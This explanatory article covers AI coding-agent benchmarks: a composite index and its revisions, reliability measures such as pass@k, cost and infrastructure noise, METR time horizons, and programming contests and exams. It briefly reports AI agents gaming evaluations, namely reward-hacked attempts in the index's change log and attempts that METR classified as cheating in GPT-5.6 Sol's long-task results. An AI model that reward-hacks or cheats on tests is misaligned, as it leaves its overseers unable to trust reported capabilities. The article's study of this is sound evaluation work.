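$$I = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b=1}^{3}\left(\frac{1}{n_b}\sum_{i=1}^{n_b}\frac{x_{bi1}+x_{bi2}+x_{bi3}}{3}\right)$$

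Here n is the number of tasks in benchmark b, and each x is the score of one attempt at task i. An attempt that ends in an error, a timeout or a safety refusal scores zero.

The scores in this table are invented:

| | FrontierCode (132 tasks) | Terminal-Bench (66) | SWE-Atlas (124) | Index | Average over all 322 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 70 | 40 | 50.0 | 46.1 |
| Agent B | 52 | 46 | 49 | 49.0 | 49.6 |

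Agent A leads the index by one point, but if every task counted equally, B would lead by three and a half. The order changes because Terminal-Bench supplies a fifth of the tasks but a third of the score, so one terminal task counts as much as two from FrontierCode. Weighting the benchmarks equally is a reasonable default, but it is still a judgement that the three kinds of work matter equally. A team that rarely works at the command line would do better to look at the separate scores and choose B.

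The three scores also differ slightly in meaning. On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas, each attempt passes or fails, so the score is a success rate. FrontierCode also gives marks for quality, so Agent B's 52 could mean that 52 percent of its patches cleared the blocking checks with full marks, or that 74 percent cleared them with the minimum mark of 70 percent.

### One row, one configuration

Each row in Artificial Analysis' public results is an "agent variant", the firm's term for a configuration. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort has two rows. The firm's *Coding Agent Benchmarks* explains that model choice, settings and the way an agent runs can all change the outcome, so a product name alone does not identify a result.

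The index can therefore help someone choose between a Claude model in Claude Code and a GPT model in Codex, but it can't show which model would score higher if both ran in the same harness.

Artificial Analysis has also described a separate comparison of harnesses, whose results it lists as coming soon. The comparison runs two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, at maximum effort in each harness. Each harness keeps its default settings unless its developer or GLM's developer has published settings for GLM, in which case both models use those settings. This keeps conditions equal, but settings chosen for GLM may not suit Luna.

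### Eight versions in seven months

The index appeared in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis has changed it in almost every month since.

| Version | Introduced | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE replaces SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA |
| 1.2 | July | SWE-Atlas answers must meet every criterion to pass; partial credit ends |
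| 1.3 | July | Further changes to SWE-Atlas scoring |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1; reward-hacked attempts score zero |
| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0, with harder tasks; DeepSWE 1.1; a new judging method for SWE-Atlas |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 replaces DeepSWE; a new AI judge and reworded criteria for SWE-Atlas |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode 2.0; Terminal-Bench 4.1; a new way of calculating cost |

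The June change replaced SWE-bench Pro, which was built from old bug fixes, with DeepSWE, whose tasks people had written from scratch. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE has 113 problems in five programming languages, gives the agent a brief prompt instead of a detailed one, and needs solutions about five and a half times as long as SWE-bench Pro's. SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected many correct patches, so an agent could score higher on DeepSWE, despite its longer tasks, just because the new tests accepted the agent's correct work.

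Replacing a benchmark can also change the agents' ranking. Suppose the firm replaced FrontierCode in the invented table with another coding benchmark, on which agent A scored 46 and agent B scored 64. A's index would rise from 50 to 52 and B's from 49 to 53, so B would overtake A although neither agent had changed.

For this reason the index is not a time series, and Artificial Analysis advises comparing scores only within the current set of benchmarks. Even SWE-Atlas, which has been in the index since May, has had four changes to its scoring. To measure progress between May and November, someone would have to run the May agents on the November tasks, which is possible only while the old models and harness versions remain available. For Terminal-Bench 4.1, where only the grading had changed, the firm regraded saved output and kept the old score wherever the new checks could not grade an attempt.

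The frequent version changes are a sensible response to broken graders and tests that have become too easy. A reader should still note the version beside any score, and treat a chart that joins scores from several versions as showing results from different tests.

### Average success and reliability

An average of three attempts does not distinguish an agent that always solves the same tasks from one that solves different tasks each time. Evaluators use three measures to separate these cases. Suppose there are N tasks, and the system has probability p of solving task i in one independent attempt:

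$$\text{pass@1} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

Pass@1 is the expected share of tasks solved in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share solved at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the share solved in all k of them.

A steady system and an erratic system can both have a pass@1 of 80 percent. The steady one always solves the same 80 percent of tasks and never solves the others, while the erratic one has an 80 percent chance of solving each task.

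| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady system | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Erratic system | 80% | 99.2% | 51.2% |

The erratic system has a 0.8 percent chance (0.2³) of failing a given task three times in a row and a 51.2 percent chance (0.8³) of solving it three times in a row. It is the better choice when results are easy to check. A programmer with good tests can run it until the tests pass, and will almost always have a solution within three attempts. The steady system is better for work that nobody checks, such as issuing refunds, once its owner knows which requests not to give it.

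These two systems show the lowest and highest pass^3 possible for a given pass@1. Pass^3 is lowest when every task has the same chance of success, and highest when the system always succeeds at some tasks and always fails at the rest. If a system's pass@1 is 80 percent, its pass^3 can therefore be anywhere from 51 to 80 percent.

Real systems fall somewhere between complete consistency on each task and an even chance on every task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, its pass@1 was 50 percent and its pass^3 about 38 percent. A system with an even chance on every task would have the same pass@1 but a pass^3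 of only 12.5 percent.

Evaluators never see p itself, so they estimate these measures from the number of successes, c, in n attempts at each task:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^{\wedge}k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

They then average the results over the tasks. Each fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures, or only successes. A task with two successes in three attempts scores 2/3 for pass@1, 1/3 for pass^2 and 0 for pass^3. The index's three attempts per task are just enough to calculate pass^3, but too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed ten times in a row.

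### What repetition can and cannot fix

Many researchers still publish a score from one attempt per task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified from three models in two harnesses to find out how much such a score depends on luck. The single-attempt score, pass@1, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked. Its standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, where a model is supposed to always choose its most likely next word. They conclude that a reported improvement of two or three points may be noise.

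SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, and a smaller benchmark is noisier. More attempts reduce this run-to-run variation, but they don't reduce the error that comes from having chosen these particular tasks. If the evaluators had drawn them at random from a large pool of similar tasks, the standard error of a score would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/k}{n}}$$

where k is the number of attempts at each of n tasks. The first variance measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and the second how much results vary between attempts at the same task.

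Suppose an agent averages 60 percent on 66 tasks, with invented variances of 0.16 between tasks and 0.08 between attempts. One attempt per task gives a standard error of 6.0 points. Three attempts reduce it to 5.3, and no number of attempts could bring it below 4.9. Repetition helps more in measuring how much the agent's score would vary if it repeated the same tasks, where three attempts reduce the standard deviation from 3.5 points to 2.0. The benefit for comparing agents falls between these two, because a harder selection of tasks usually lowers both agents' scores.

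Three attempts per task are well worth having, but beyond that, adding tasks usually helps more than adding repeats. However, good tasks take a lot of work to write, whereas repeats only need computing time.

### Cost and time per task

Artificial Analysis reports the average cost of a task alongside the score, using the same three steps of averaging. It calculates cost from API prices, which providers charge developers for each token a model reads or writes. A harness sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step, so most of what the model reads is text it has already processed. Providers can cache that text and charge less for it, which complicates the calculation.

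For example, suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens during a job and writes 40,000. The provider charges $5 per million tokens for new input, $0.50 for cached input and $25 for output. (These figures are invented, and they leave out the fee some providers charge for storing text in the cache.) If 90 percent of the input comes from the cache, the job costs

$$0.2 \times \$5 + 1.8 \times \$0.50 + 0.04 \times \$25 = \$2.90$$

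If only half comes from the cache, the same job costs $6.50. In most cases, Artificial Analysis combines the token counts from its test runs with a separate, live measurement of how often each model's input comes from the cache. The published cost is therefore an estimate of a typical API customer's bill, not what the firm paid.

Many people who use coding agents pay for a subscription instead. On a $200 monthly plan, each of these jobs costs 50 cents for somebody who runs 400 a month and $20 for somebody who runs ten. At API prices, the 400 jobs would cost $1,160. Readers can't work out either per-job figure from the published cost, although it probably gives some idea of how quickly an agent would use up a plan's allowance.

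Companies also use API prices to express how much work their agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* values the median researcher's daily use of models in October 2026 at $2,400, and use at the 90th percentile at $23,000. These figures apply list prices to OpenAI's use of its own models, so they measure the volume of use rather than OpenAI's spending.

A low cost per task can also mislead if the agent often fails. Dividing that cost by the success rate gives the cost per solved task. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 40 percent of the time costs $5 per solved task, while one that costs $3 and succeeds 75 percent of the time costs $4. This calculation assumes that spotting failures is free. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking each result, the engineer's time may well cost more than the model's.

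In Datacurve's May 2026 tests on DeepSWE, as VentureBeat reported, agents that wrote more tokens, ran longer or cost more did not consistently solve more tasks. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 offered the best results for the money.

METR's proposed "expenditure horizon" compares the cost of agents with the cost of people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better value only below that budget. METR tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, while the apparent gains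 of two older models were noise. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

That is only one unusual task, the human cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have since appeared. But the method improves on cost per task because it also counts the computing power an agent uses for experiments and shows whether spending more still produces more results.

The index measures time per task from start to finish, including the model's reasoning, the commands it runs and the wait for the provider to respond. An agent that uses a fast model can therefore still be slow if it takes many steps. Running time can also affect the score, since an attempt that exceeds the time limit scores zero.

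### The computer the agent runs on

An agent's score, unlike a score on a static benchmark, can depend on the computer that runs the test. The agent installs and runs programs, and it can fail if the machine has too little memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an earlier edition of the benchmark. The company's engineers had noticed that their scores did not match the official leaderboard and that up to 6 percent of tasks were failing because of faults in the test system.

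The cause was how the two systems enforced memory limits. Each task ran in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer, with a recommended amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but shut the container down as soon as it used more, so a brief spike could end a good attempt. The official leaderboard's system allowed such spikes.

The engineers then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six levels of resources. The share of attempts lost to system faults fell from 5.8 percent under the strictest limits to 2.1 percent with three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5 percent with no limit. The success rate hardly changed up to three times the recommended resources, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that level and no limit, the success rate rose by almost four percentage points, while faults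 fell by only 1.6. Overall, the success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than under the strictest limits.

The last part of that rise came from agents using methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard Python packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves and pass under either limit. The memory limit therefore partly determines which approaches succeed, and can favour one model over another.

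The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the usual memory raised scores by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic also saw scores rise with memory in its other models but did not test rival models rigorously. Its engineers also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, perhaps because the service responded more slowly when it was busy, but they did not measure this.

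They recommend that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the container stops. They also recommend that readers doubt any lead of less than three points unless the two set-ups match. That threshold seems sound for coding benchmarks, and perhaps lenient for a benchmark with only 66 tasks. Leads of one or two points are common on leaderboards, and buyers would lose little by treating them as ties.

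Technical trouble can also remove tasks from an evaluation. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems when it tested its 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solved 70 percent of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would have been 67 percent.

### METR's time horizon

An agent's success rate depends on how hard the tasks are, so rates from different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable. METR's time horizon expresses difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete a task, a unit that can stay the same across sets of tasks. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time.

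To find it, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

P is the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same kind of curve as the Elo formula, with task length in place of an opponent's rating. If h is eight hours and β is 1, the agent should solve 89 percent of one-hour tasks, half of eight-hour tasks and 25 percent of 24-hour tasks.

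The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean an agent can do an employee's daily work, because METR's testers start with little background knowledge. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would often need less time.

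Buyers who need an agent to succeed more than half the time can look at the 80 percent horizon, which METR also publishes. With β equal to 1, it is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. The two horizons are not independent measurements, because h and β determine the whole curve. METR (2026) points out that an agent's 80 percent horizon can therefore fall when it gets better at very hard tasks. For example, success on more long tasks might raise h from 10 hours to 12 and flatten the curve from β = 1 to β = 0.8. The 80 percent horizon would then drop from 2.5 hours to 2.1, even if the agent did no worse on any short task.

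METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

In March 2025, METR put the time horizon of the leading models at about 50 minutes. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's plot before the latest update showed horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

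### Why long horizons are hard to measure

METR warns in the title of its update that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". To locate the point where an agent fails half the time, METR needs many tasks around and beyond that point, and long tasks are scarce. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Even after this expansion, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times its estimated horizon.

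The problem was worse for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR, where she works, estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved so many of the tasks that few failures were left to determine where the curve lay. By May, METR was labelling any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks, and in November it added much longer ones.

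With so few informative tasks, the scoring of a handful of attempts can dominate the estimate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which METR classified some attempts as cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol's estimated horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The higher estimate is far outside the range in which METR trusts the test.

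More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. Having two professionals attempt each of 50 tasks that last 30 hours would take 3,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun, this would cost $450,000, not counting the cost of designing the tasks or replacing people who gave up.

Long work also tends to involve judgement that a program can't check, so METR's update includes more open-ended tasks. In one, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A horizon calculated only from tasks with checkable answers doesn't reflect these weaknesses.

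OpenAI's records of its own research suggest how much this can matter. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By METR's formula, an agent with a 12-hour horizon (the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6) should solve 80 percent of three-hour tasks if β is 1. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two organisations used different tasks and different ways of judging success. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. Even within OpenAI's research, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

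## Programming contests and exam scores as measures of economic progress

Timing professionals on 30-hour tasks is expensive, so much of the public evidence of AI progress comes from two older kinds of test, programming contests and exam-style static benchmarks. The best AI systems have now beaten the best human contestants, and those wins can be compared with more than a year of results on professional work.

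### What a contest problem contains

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) reproduces a medium-difficulty problem from Codeforces, a website that holds regular programming contests. Someone types a string, s, one letter at a time, but in place of any letter may press Backspace, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must decide whether the result could be a second string, t. Typing "ababa" this way can produce "ba" but not "bb".

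The problem statement also gives the input and output format, some sample cases with their answers, and the limits. Each string can have up to 100,000 letters, and the program has two seconds to run and 256 megabytes of memory. Checking every combination of letters and Backspaces could take 2^100,000 steps. One faster method is to compare the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves one letter back in both. If they differ, it drops two letters from s, because pressing Backspace in place of a letter also removes the letter before it. If the program matches every letter of t this way, the answer is yes.

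The solution takes about 25 lines of code. A server runs it on hidden tests, and the contestant learns whether it passed them all, though not always why it failed. The hard part is finding the algorithm. The contestant doesn't have to ask what a client meant, read a colleague's code or write code that others will maintain.

Codeforces rates its contestants by a method similar to Elo. To place an AI system on that scale, researchers run it on problems from real contests and work out where it would have finished. AlphaCode, the 2022 system that Li and Choi's team built at DeepMind, earned an estimated rating of 1238 from ten contests. That was higher than 72 percent of the users who had competed in the previous six months, yet in an average contest 54 percent of entrants did better than AlphaCode. The team suspects the two figures differ because stronger contestants enter more often. Both percentages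 compare AlphaCode with people who enter programming contests, not with programmers in general.

AlphaCode's rank also depended on speed, because contestants lose points for taking longer. The share of entrants ahead of it could have been from 48 to 77 percent, depending on the time penalty. A laboratory with more processors could therefore have got a better rank with the same model.

### From AlphaCode to perfect scores

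AlphaCode is now outdated, but its design shows that contest results have long described whole systems and not just models. For each problem, the model wrote up to a million programs. Software ran them on the sample cases and discarded about 99 percent. It then grouped the rest by their output on further inputs, generated by a second model, and submitted up to ten programs, one from each of the largest groups. The system solved 21.0 percent of a set of problems kept out of its training data when it wrote a thousand programs per problem, and 34.2 percent when it wrote a million.

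In 2025, AI systems reached the level of the best students at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where teams of three share one computer for five hours. The winning team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11 of the 12 problems, according to the ICPC (2025) scoreboard. OpenAI's system solved all 12, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest*. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Willison (2025) confirmed that the models could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, enough for second place by Google DeepMind's (2025) calculation.

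School students compete individually in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), attempting six problems worth 100 points each over two days. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* reported that only five of the 330 human contestants beat OpenAI's system in 2025. A year earlier, OpenAI's entry narrowly missed a bronze medal.

In 2026, an OpenAI system won both divisions of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for a dozen of the world's best programmers. It scored 8,300 points in the algorithm division to the runner-up's 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*. The system solved all five problems, including two that no human finalist solved. OpenAI sponsored the event. One of its researchers described the system as a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness for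 using more computing power, and said that it could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

An Nvidia system then outscored the human winner of the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), in an unofficial run that the IOI did not supervise. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system scored 535.4 out of 600. The top human score was 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). The run took place during the olympiad, before the problems became public, and under the same limits on time, submissions and internet use that the contestants had.

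Much of that performance probably came from the harness. The model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the harness submits ten dissimilar ones and feeds their scores into the next round. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions allowed per problem. On the 2025 problems, a more general version of the system averaged 304 points with one program per problem and 502 after five rounds. A gold medal required 438.3. The scoring rules help this method because the harness keeps the best result on each part of a problem. Two programs that each solve a different half can together earn full marks, whereas a customer would need one program that solves the whole problem.

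By October, models no longer needed such an elaborate setup. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) ran models on three years of olympiad problems in OpenCode, a general-purpose harness, with no internet access and no scores from the official grader. Each model had to submit a single program per problem. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra both scored 100 percent, at $5.31 and $6.50 per problem respectively. Gemini averaged 24 minutes per problem, while human contestants have five hours to solve three problems.

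A model without such a harness can do much worse. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 at medium effort with one response per problem, and the model scored below the average IOI contestant on all but one task. In Vals AI's test, the somewhat newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91 percent. The models, settings and problems all differ, so the gap can't be attributed to the harness alone.

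A small test from November shows the same dependence. In a Codeforces contest on 21 November, only one of 519 entrants solved a certain problem, and it took him 39 minutes after he had finished all the others. Five days later, journalists gave the problem to three models without internet access. According to 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in about 12 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in about 15. Both programs gave the same answers as a slow but reliable one on thousands of small cases, but nobody submitted them to the official judge. Claude Opus 5.5 returned only a command to write and run a program that would check its idea. The journalists had switched off its tools for that run, so the command never ran and Claude produced no solution. The models had only this problem to solve, while the human entrants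 had two hours for seven.

There is no newer result from the ICPC. ICPCNews had announced the 2026 World Finals for November, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

### Exams that no longer separate the best models

MMLU, released in 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to law. GPQA, released in 2023, has 448 harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would help little. In the original tests, experts in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, while skilled people from other fields answered 34 percent correctly even with web access. In 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. They discarded questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so scores at launch were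 bound to be low.

An exam loses its value for comparing the best models when they all get about the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure this saturation with an index based on the best score, s₁, the fifth-best, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right], \qquad SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}$$

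The index is close to 1 when the gap between the top five models is small compared with the uncertainty in their scores. If the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth-best 88, the index is 0.84 (high saturation) on an exam with 400 questions and 0.41 (moderate saturation) on an exam with 10,000.

Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 had an index of at least 0.7. The share was 43 percent among those less than two years old and 55 percent among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a similar age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to draw a conclusion.

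The count of 29 depends on a debatable choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of n where an ordinary standard error would use n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. An exam of 10,000 questions is therefore treated as if it had 100. Under the ordinary formula, the four-point gap in the example would be more than nine standard errors, which suggests that the exam can distinguish the models. When the researchers tried the ordinary formula, only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little (rank correlation 0.92). The finding that longer exams saturate less is also partly a result of how the index is defined.

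A high value can mean that the top models have mastered the material or that they are all stuck at the same low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. If the exam is a valid test of a skill, scores bunched near 100 percent are good news, but they can't help anyone choose between the models.

### The falling price of a score

The price of reaching a given exam score can keep falling after the best models have mastered the exam. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that this price falls about 13-fold a year. The price of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. That is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the typical rate.

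Earlier estimates of how fast prices fall also varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites work in which the price per token at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. Other researchers had found that the rate differed between mathematics benchmarks, with the cost of a correct answer falling 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024.

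This is the most directly economic figure that exams provide. If a company pays $300,000 to have a model sort a large archive, a 13-fold fall in price would cut the bill to about $23,000. Cheaper models also reach more people. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less on measures including MMLU and GPQA.

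But a falling price for a given exam score applies only to work that models can already do, so it is weak evidence of whether they can do anything new. The measure also shares the exam's weaknesses. If developers train a small model heavily on exam-like questions, the price of the score will fall faster than the price of the ability it is meant to measure.

### Contests, exams and agent benchmarks compared

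| | Programming contests | Exam-style tests | Agent benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness to paid work | Low: a short program for a fully stated problem | Low: a question with a known answer | Moderate to high: many tasks come from real jobs |
| Need to find context | None | None | Very little in GDPval; a great deal in AA-Briefcase |
| Freshness | New problems at every contest | Fixed questions, often several years old | Mixed: old public bug fixes, newly written tasks, private projects |
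| Human reference | Strong: many people attempt the same problems against the clock | A sample of experts, if any | Often one professional's work or an estimated time |
| Headroom | None on the IOI for the top two models | Little on about half of the exams studied | Almost none on the repaired SWE-bench Pro; a lot on GDPx and the Remote Labor Index |
| Cost to run | About $96 for Gemini 4 Argon on 18 IOI problems | From a fraction of a cent per question | About $2 per attempt in HAL's 2025 tests; up to $30 per project in the first Remote Labor Index tests |
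| Ease of cheating | Hard with new problems and no internet | Easy if the questions are in the training data | Many routes, including published fixes and weak graders |

### What the older tests do well

Contests deal with contamination better than most agent benchmarks. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* repeats an old warning that GPT-4 regularly solved easy Codeforces problems published before 5 September 2021 but none published afterwards, so it had probably memorised the earlier ones. New contests make it possible to repeat this comparison every few weeks. Vals AI used the 2026 olympiad in the same way, and Gemini can't have achieved its perfect score through memorisation because the problems were released after its training.

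The protection doesn't last, because the problems and solutions soon appear online. Copies of the problems may also come with weaker tests than the originals. Li and Choi's team found that in earlier collections of contest problems, 30 to 60 percent of the programs that passed the tests were wrong. They reduced this to 4 percent by generating more tests. A score on recycled contest problems is therefore less reliable than a result from the contest itself.

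The other main advantage of programming contests is that many people enter them. A single Codeforces contest produces exact times for hundreds of people, whereas METR had measured human times for only a few of its long tasks. Contestants also want to win, so their times are probably closer to their best than those of people paid to try a benchmark task.

Exams can't match that, but they are extremely cheap. At 0.04 cents per question, a test as long as GPQA costs about 18 cents, so an evaluator could run it a hundred times for $18. An exam also needs no tools or virtual computer, so there is much less in the set-up that could favour one model. A developer can use an exam to check overnight whether a change has damaged a model's knowledge of chemistry, and has little reason to run an agent benchmark for that.

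### What they leave out

Vals AI argues that the IOI is relevant to the real world because it tests C++ skills that apply directly to software development. The skill of writing a correct algorithm does apply, but it is only part of a programmer's job. Maintainers who reviewed patches for METR rejected many that had passed their tests, for reasons that contest judges don't consider. The best harness may also differ between contests and software development, since Arjmandi found that Anthropic's harness helped Claude on contest problems but hurt it on repositories.

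The enterprise benchmark study mentioned above tested the same objection on office work. JV Roig of Kamiwaza AI, who wrote the study, uses the term "agentic disconnect" for the failure of standard tests to measure the multi-step tool use that companies need. Roig wrote 19 task templates for everyday jobs such as organising files, finding facts in long documents, analysing spreadsheets and querying databases. Software filled each template with random values 30 times to make 570 tasks, so that a memorised answer would be useless. Most of the 35 model configurations ran through the whole set eight times.

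Roig concluded that standard rankings are poor predictors of success on such tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors, although standard benchmarks generally ranked the newer models higher. A company that upgraded based on those benchmarks could have got a worse agent.

The study is from October 2025, and its models were old or small even then. Nearly all had open weights, and the only one from a leading closed developer was Claude 3.5 Haiku. The 570 tasks come from 19 templates, so they sample a narrow range of work, and Kamiwaza has a commercial interest in showing that companies need a different benchmark. Some reversals within two model families are also compatible with a strong correlation across all models. Still, the study shows that a higher exam score does not guarantee better results on a company's own routine tasks, even fairly simple ones.

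### Whether contest wins foreshadow economic value

One can reasonably argue that contest and exam scores measure economic progress, because a system that can invent algorithms faster than any human has a general reasoning skill that should eventually be useful at work. Success in contests did come before gains in paid work. OpenAI's system solved every ICPC problem in September 2025, when the best agent on the Remote Labor Index could complete 2.5 percent of its freelance projects. The best published rate is now 15.8 percent. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. Spending doesn't measure value, but few companies would spend so much without expecting customers.

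The order of events is weak evidence, however, because almost every AI score rose over the same period. Any test that models passed early would seem to predict whatever they learned to do next. The evidence would be stronger if the systems that do best in contests also did best at professional work, but this is doubtful among the leading models. GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on Vals AI's olympiad test, nine points above GPT-5.6 Sol, but it rated below Sol on GDPval-AA's office tasks. Meta's Muse Wonder Full trails Claude Opus 5.5 by 15 points on the olympiad test but is practically level with it on GDPval-AA. These are only two pairs of models in different harnesses, and a comparison that included much weaker models would probably show more agreement.

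In late 2026, AI models helped prove two long-standing mathematical conjectures, but the best model on GDPx scored only 19.3 percent that November. The same month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Three days later, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s.

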